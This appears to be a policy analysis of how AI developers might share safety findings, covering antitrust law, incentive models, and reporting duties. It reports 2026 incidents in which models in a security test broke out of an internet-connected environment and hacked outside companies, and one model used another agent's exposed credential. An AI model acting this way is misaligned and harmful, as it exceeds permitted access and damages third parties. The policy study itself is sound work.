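Antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another, especially about prices, costs and future products. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and a 2015 law exempted such sharing from antitrust rules. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in late 2025, then renewed it only for limited periods. The exemption covers information about signs of attacks and defences against them, so it might cover a jailbreak but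 probably not a finding about how a model behaves during training.

Agreements to act together are legally riskier than warnings. The Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reported that, after the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. Rivals that agreed to delay their products would face much more antitrust scrutiny than rivals that told each other about a vulnerability.

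### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

Four developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside companies' systems during security tests. All four had used Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, and its test environment had an internet connection by mistake. The cases make an unusually good test of timing because one cause produced all of them:

| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
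|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July |
| OpenAI | No date given | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta | No date given | Late July, by Irregular's account | 5 August |
| Google | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by 24 July. It told Irregular and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

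Irregular told OpenAI about its case two days after hearing from Anthropic, according to OpenAI (2026), and OpenAI published an account within a week. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, but Meta gave no date. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* quotes Irregular as saying it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Meta confirmed its case the day a news site reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

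Google waited about seven weeks to disclose publicly that an AI model had breached three companies during a security test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that the break-ins had caused no harm and did not warrant disclosure, as News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reported. Google said it had informed the affected companies and federal authorities.

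Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's account mentions warning a rival or the Forum before publication, nor do press reports of Meta's and Google's statements. Members may still have warned one another through the Forum, whose exchanges are confidential. According to the public record, news reached OpenAI, Meta and Google through their common supplier.

Most of the delay came before anyone knew about the incidents. Anthropic's earliest dates from April, but Anthropic did not find its incidents until July, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted a search. A warning in April might have prevented Google's earliest incident, which dates from May, but no payment or penalty for reporting could have produced that warning, because nobody was looking for incidents yet.

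The later delays are weaker evidence about motives, because Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account, and four cases are too few to distinguish caution from reluctance. A related case suggests that an independent tester shortens the delay. On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a test. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both the institute and OpenAI had published accounts by the next day. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about an incident the institute was publishing.

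### Four kinds of safety finding

Whether a mechanism from auction theory or peer prediction could help depends on what developers would share. Four kinds of finding differ in ways that matter to the theorems:

| | Misuse classifier | Attack pattern | Incident report | Finding of misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can others check it later? | Yes, on hidden test cases | Usually, by trying it on their own models | Partly, from logs and victims | Only with access to the model |
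| Do peers know something related? | Yes, if they see similar misuse | Often, unless the attack is new | Rarely, unless they share a supplier | Sometimes, if they train models in similar ways |
| Can a developer withhold it unnoticed? | Yes, by sending an older version | Yes, until somebody else meets the attack | Yes, unless a victim or tester speaks up | Yes |
| What does sharing give away? | Work that a rival would otherwise have to do | A weakness in the developer's own model | What the model is able to do | Possibly how the developer trains its models |

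A misuse classifier, a model that recognises dangerous requests or answers, is the closest match to a hypothesis in the theory, because a mediator can test it on cases with known answers and pay for the improvement, as in Abernethy and Frongillo's market. The mediator would need a secret collection of real dangerous requests, and developers might hesitate to hand theirs over. Attackers also change their methods, so a classifier that does well on past requests may miss new ones. A developer could still keep its best version for itself, but it would give up the payment.

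Attack patterns are harder to score because peer prediction penalises a developer for reporting a new kind of jailbreak that its peers have not yet seen. A mediator could instead pay the first reporter once other developers find the same attack in their own records. However, a dishonest developer could stage this confirmation by attacking its rivals through anonymous accounts. It would be safer to pay for a jailbreak that works when the mediator tries it, since this does not rely on the rivals.

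A mediator handling an incident report has to establish what happened and whether the developer left anything out. In 2026, several developers had related knowledge of the same fault because of Irregular's role. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that the incidents drew attention to the industry's reliance on Irregular. A mediator could ask a common supplier to confirm each developer's account, but if an incident involved only one developer's systems, the mediator would have nobody to ask.

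A finding of misalignment is evidence that a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. Another developer can test its own models for the same behaviour, but finding nothing would not refute the report, because the models differ. If a developer never mentions such a finding, its rivals cannot tell that it was withheld. In September 2026, according to A News, OpenAI published six examples of misalignment that it had not previously disclosed, along with a new framework for reporting incidents, but outsiders cannot tell how many examples it left out.

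An outside investigator with enough access could check such findings. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says it has signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The agreement gives METR wide-ranging access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents. This arrangement is closer to the audits of Argentina's credit registry than to a scoring rule, but METR can also look for what the developer omitted, which cannot be found by scoring submitted reports.

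### When one accident harms every developer

In Dorner and colleagues' competitive game, a developer gains when its rivals' estimates get worse. Safety may be different, because a serious accident at one company can make customers and lawmakers wary of all developers. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, adds this shared harm to the game.

Let h be the harm that a developer suffers from each unit of its rivals' average squared error, measured against a competitive gain of 1. Its reward becomes

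(1 − h) × (average squared error of the others) − λ × (its own squared error).

In the earlier example of five holders with 20 samples each, noise of variance 100 raises the others' error by 4 if they trust the common average, and leaves the noisy developer's own error unchanged. Its reward therefore changes by 4(1 − h). The charge C that deters noise, which had to exceed 1/15 in the original game, now has to exceed (1 − h)/15:

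| Shared harm, h | Change in reward from adding the noise | Charge needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | More than 1/15 |
| 0.5 | +2 | More than 1/30 |
| 1 | 0 | None |
| 1.5 | −2 | None |

Once h exceeds 1, sabotage loses money even without a mechanism. Suppose each unit of error in rivals' models brings a developer an extra €1 million of business but raises the probability of a serious accident by 0.3 percentage points. If an accident anywhere costs every developer €500 million, each unit of error costs the developer €1.5 million on average, so h is 1.5. The noise, which adds four units of error, then earns the developer €4 million but costs it an average of €6 million.

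Withholding data costs the developer much less than sabotage. Suppose it keeps its 20 samples to itself but still receives the average of the other 80. Its own error remains 1, and its rivals' error rises only from 1 to 1.25. It gains €250,000 in business but loses €375,000 through the higher risk of an accident, a net loss of €125,000. If preparing the report would cost more than €125,000, the developer is better off not reporting. Reporting would save the five developers a total of €1.875 million by lowering the risk, but the developer deciding whether to report counts only its own share.

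A report can easily cost more than €125,000, partly because of the effort and liability involved. Anthropic's thorough search covered 481 million transcripts and found the three incidents it had first disclosed and one more (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a group of state attorneys general asked it to preserve all documents that might be relevant, The Straits Times reported.

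Embarrassment also falls mainly on the developer that reports. In its account, Anthropic distinguished its incidents from OpenAI's and noted that its newest model had stopped once it recognised a real target. Google likewise said that its model had acted appropriately. If all the harm to reputation were shared, the companies would have little reason to draw such comparisons. Nobody has measured h. It may be above 1 for a catastrophe and well below 1 for a finding that only makes one company look careless.

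### When the players are AI agents

So far the developers have been the players, but AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could also exchange what they learn directly. An agent that pays invoices might discover that a certain phrase signals fraud and share this rule with agents at other companies. Agents from different developers can already affect one another without anyone planning it. In the UK test, an OpenAI model used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view.

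Many of the mechanisms rely on each holder having one identity, which is easier to check for banks than for AI agents. An agent's operator can start a thousand copies in minutes, and a copy that loses its reputation by lying can return under a new name. The mediator could discourage this by requiring a deposit for each identity, but then the operators with the most money could enter the most agents.

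Copies also weaken the assumption that holders make independent errors. If the errors of n equally accurate agents have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their reports gives only as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports would. A thousand agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones, and even a correlation of 0.1 leaves them worth about ten. A mediator that counts a thousand separate confirmations will be far too confident. Peer prediction would make matters worse by rewarding the mistakes they share.

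The mediator could compare an agent only with agents built on other developers' models. This would help, but developers train their models on much of the same public text, so their errors may still be related. The mediator could also treat all of one operator's agents as a single holder and make the operator liable for what they report. The operator would then be the player, with the same motives to withhold information as a developer. Cobben and colleagues' experiments could not show whether an agent would respond to payment at all, because they paid the models nothing.

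### Paying developers for safety findings

A developer usually cannot capture the full value of its safety improvements to others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes this problem for a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. The provider can give the model safety training that benefits all the firms, and each firm can add its own. Accidents harm only the firms, so the provider profits from safety only through the access fees it negotiates.

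Let n be the number of safety examples the provider collects and k the number a firm adds. The firm's model is then as safe as if it had trained on

k + n^ρ

examples of the firm's own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's examples fit the firm's task less well. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the provider captures half of what its safety work is worth to the firms. With flat subscription fees, Tsoy's formulas imply that it collects only about a quarter of the examples that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms would collect some themselves in either case. The firms make up the difference, so the final models are just as safe, but each firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for everybody.

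Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider might help. By the same logic, a common fund could pay developers for sharing classifiers and jailbreaks that help their rivals. But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, and it covers how much companies invest in safety, not whether they report what they find.

Paying developers to report incidents works badly. If admitting a break-in would cost a developer €20 million in lost business and legal risk, a payment of €1 million will not persuade it to report. A payment of €25 million might, but then the developer would profit from having an incident. Paying for classifiers doesn't create this problem, because a developer cannot earn more from them by being careless.

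### Requiring reports and auditing them

A legal duty to report avoids paying developers for accidents because it penalises silence. How well it deters silence depends on the chance of getting caught. If auditors would discover one unreported incident in ten, California's maximum fine of $1 million costs a silent developer $100,000 on average. At that detection rate, the fine would have to be at least $20 million to deter a developer that would lose $2 million by reporting. A $2 million fine would be enough only if auditors found every unreported incident. Limited immunity, like the protection that pilots get for prompt reports, could reduce what developers lose by reporting.

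The strongest objection is that a duty to report incidents gives developers a reason not to look for them. Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it searched, and a company that hadn't searched would have had nothing to report. Auditors would therefore need to examine developers' records directly, or the law would have to require regular searches. The Frontier Model Forum argues that short reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if developers are expected to have already found the cause, although a law could require a brief notice first and an analysis later.

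Lawmakers also have to decide which companies to regulate. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a developer that makes a general model and a specialist company that adapts it. Suppose each earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each pays half the square of the safety that it adds. Their formulas, with the split of revenue held fixed, then give:

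| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and finished product 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The weak rule makes the product less safe because the developer can stop investing and leave the specialist to meet the standard. With a strong rule for both, each can count on the other's effort, and both earn more. A weak rule does not backfire this way in Tsoy's model, which makes different assumptions about costs and competition, so the effect depends on those assumptions. Neither model includes reporting, but a reporting duty that applied only to the companies that adapt models might similarly lead developers to test less.

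### Publishing openly

Open publication reaches smaller developers, outside researchers and possible victims, none of whom belong to the Forum. It can also prompt discoveries, as OpenAI's disclosure did in July 2026, that a private message to a few rivals might not. Some companies already publish regularly about threats. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for instance, describes how attackers use AI, drawing on the group's own research and on investigations of real attacks.

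Attackers can read these publications too. The Forum says it plans to share some tools and resources that are too sensitive to release publicly, and an unfixed jailbreak is an obvious candidate. A developer could publish it once its own model is protected, but its rivals' models might still be vulnerable.

Openness can also make the most honest company look the most dangerous. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), a 10 August entry in a public database of AI incidents, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Google's models had broken into systems in May, but Google had not disclosed this, so someone reading the entry in August would have concluded that its models had caused no such incidents.
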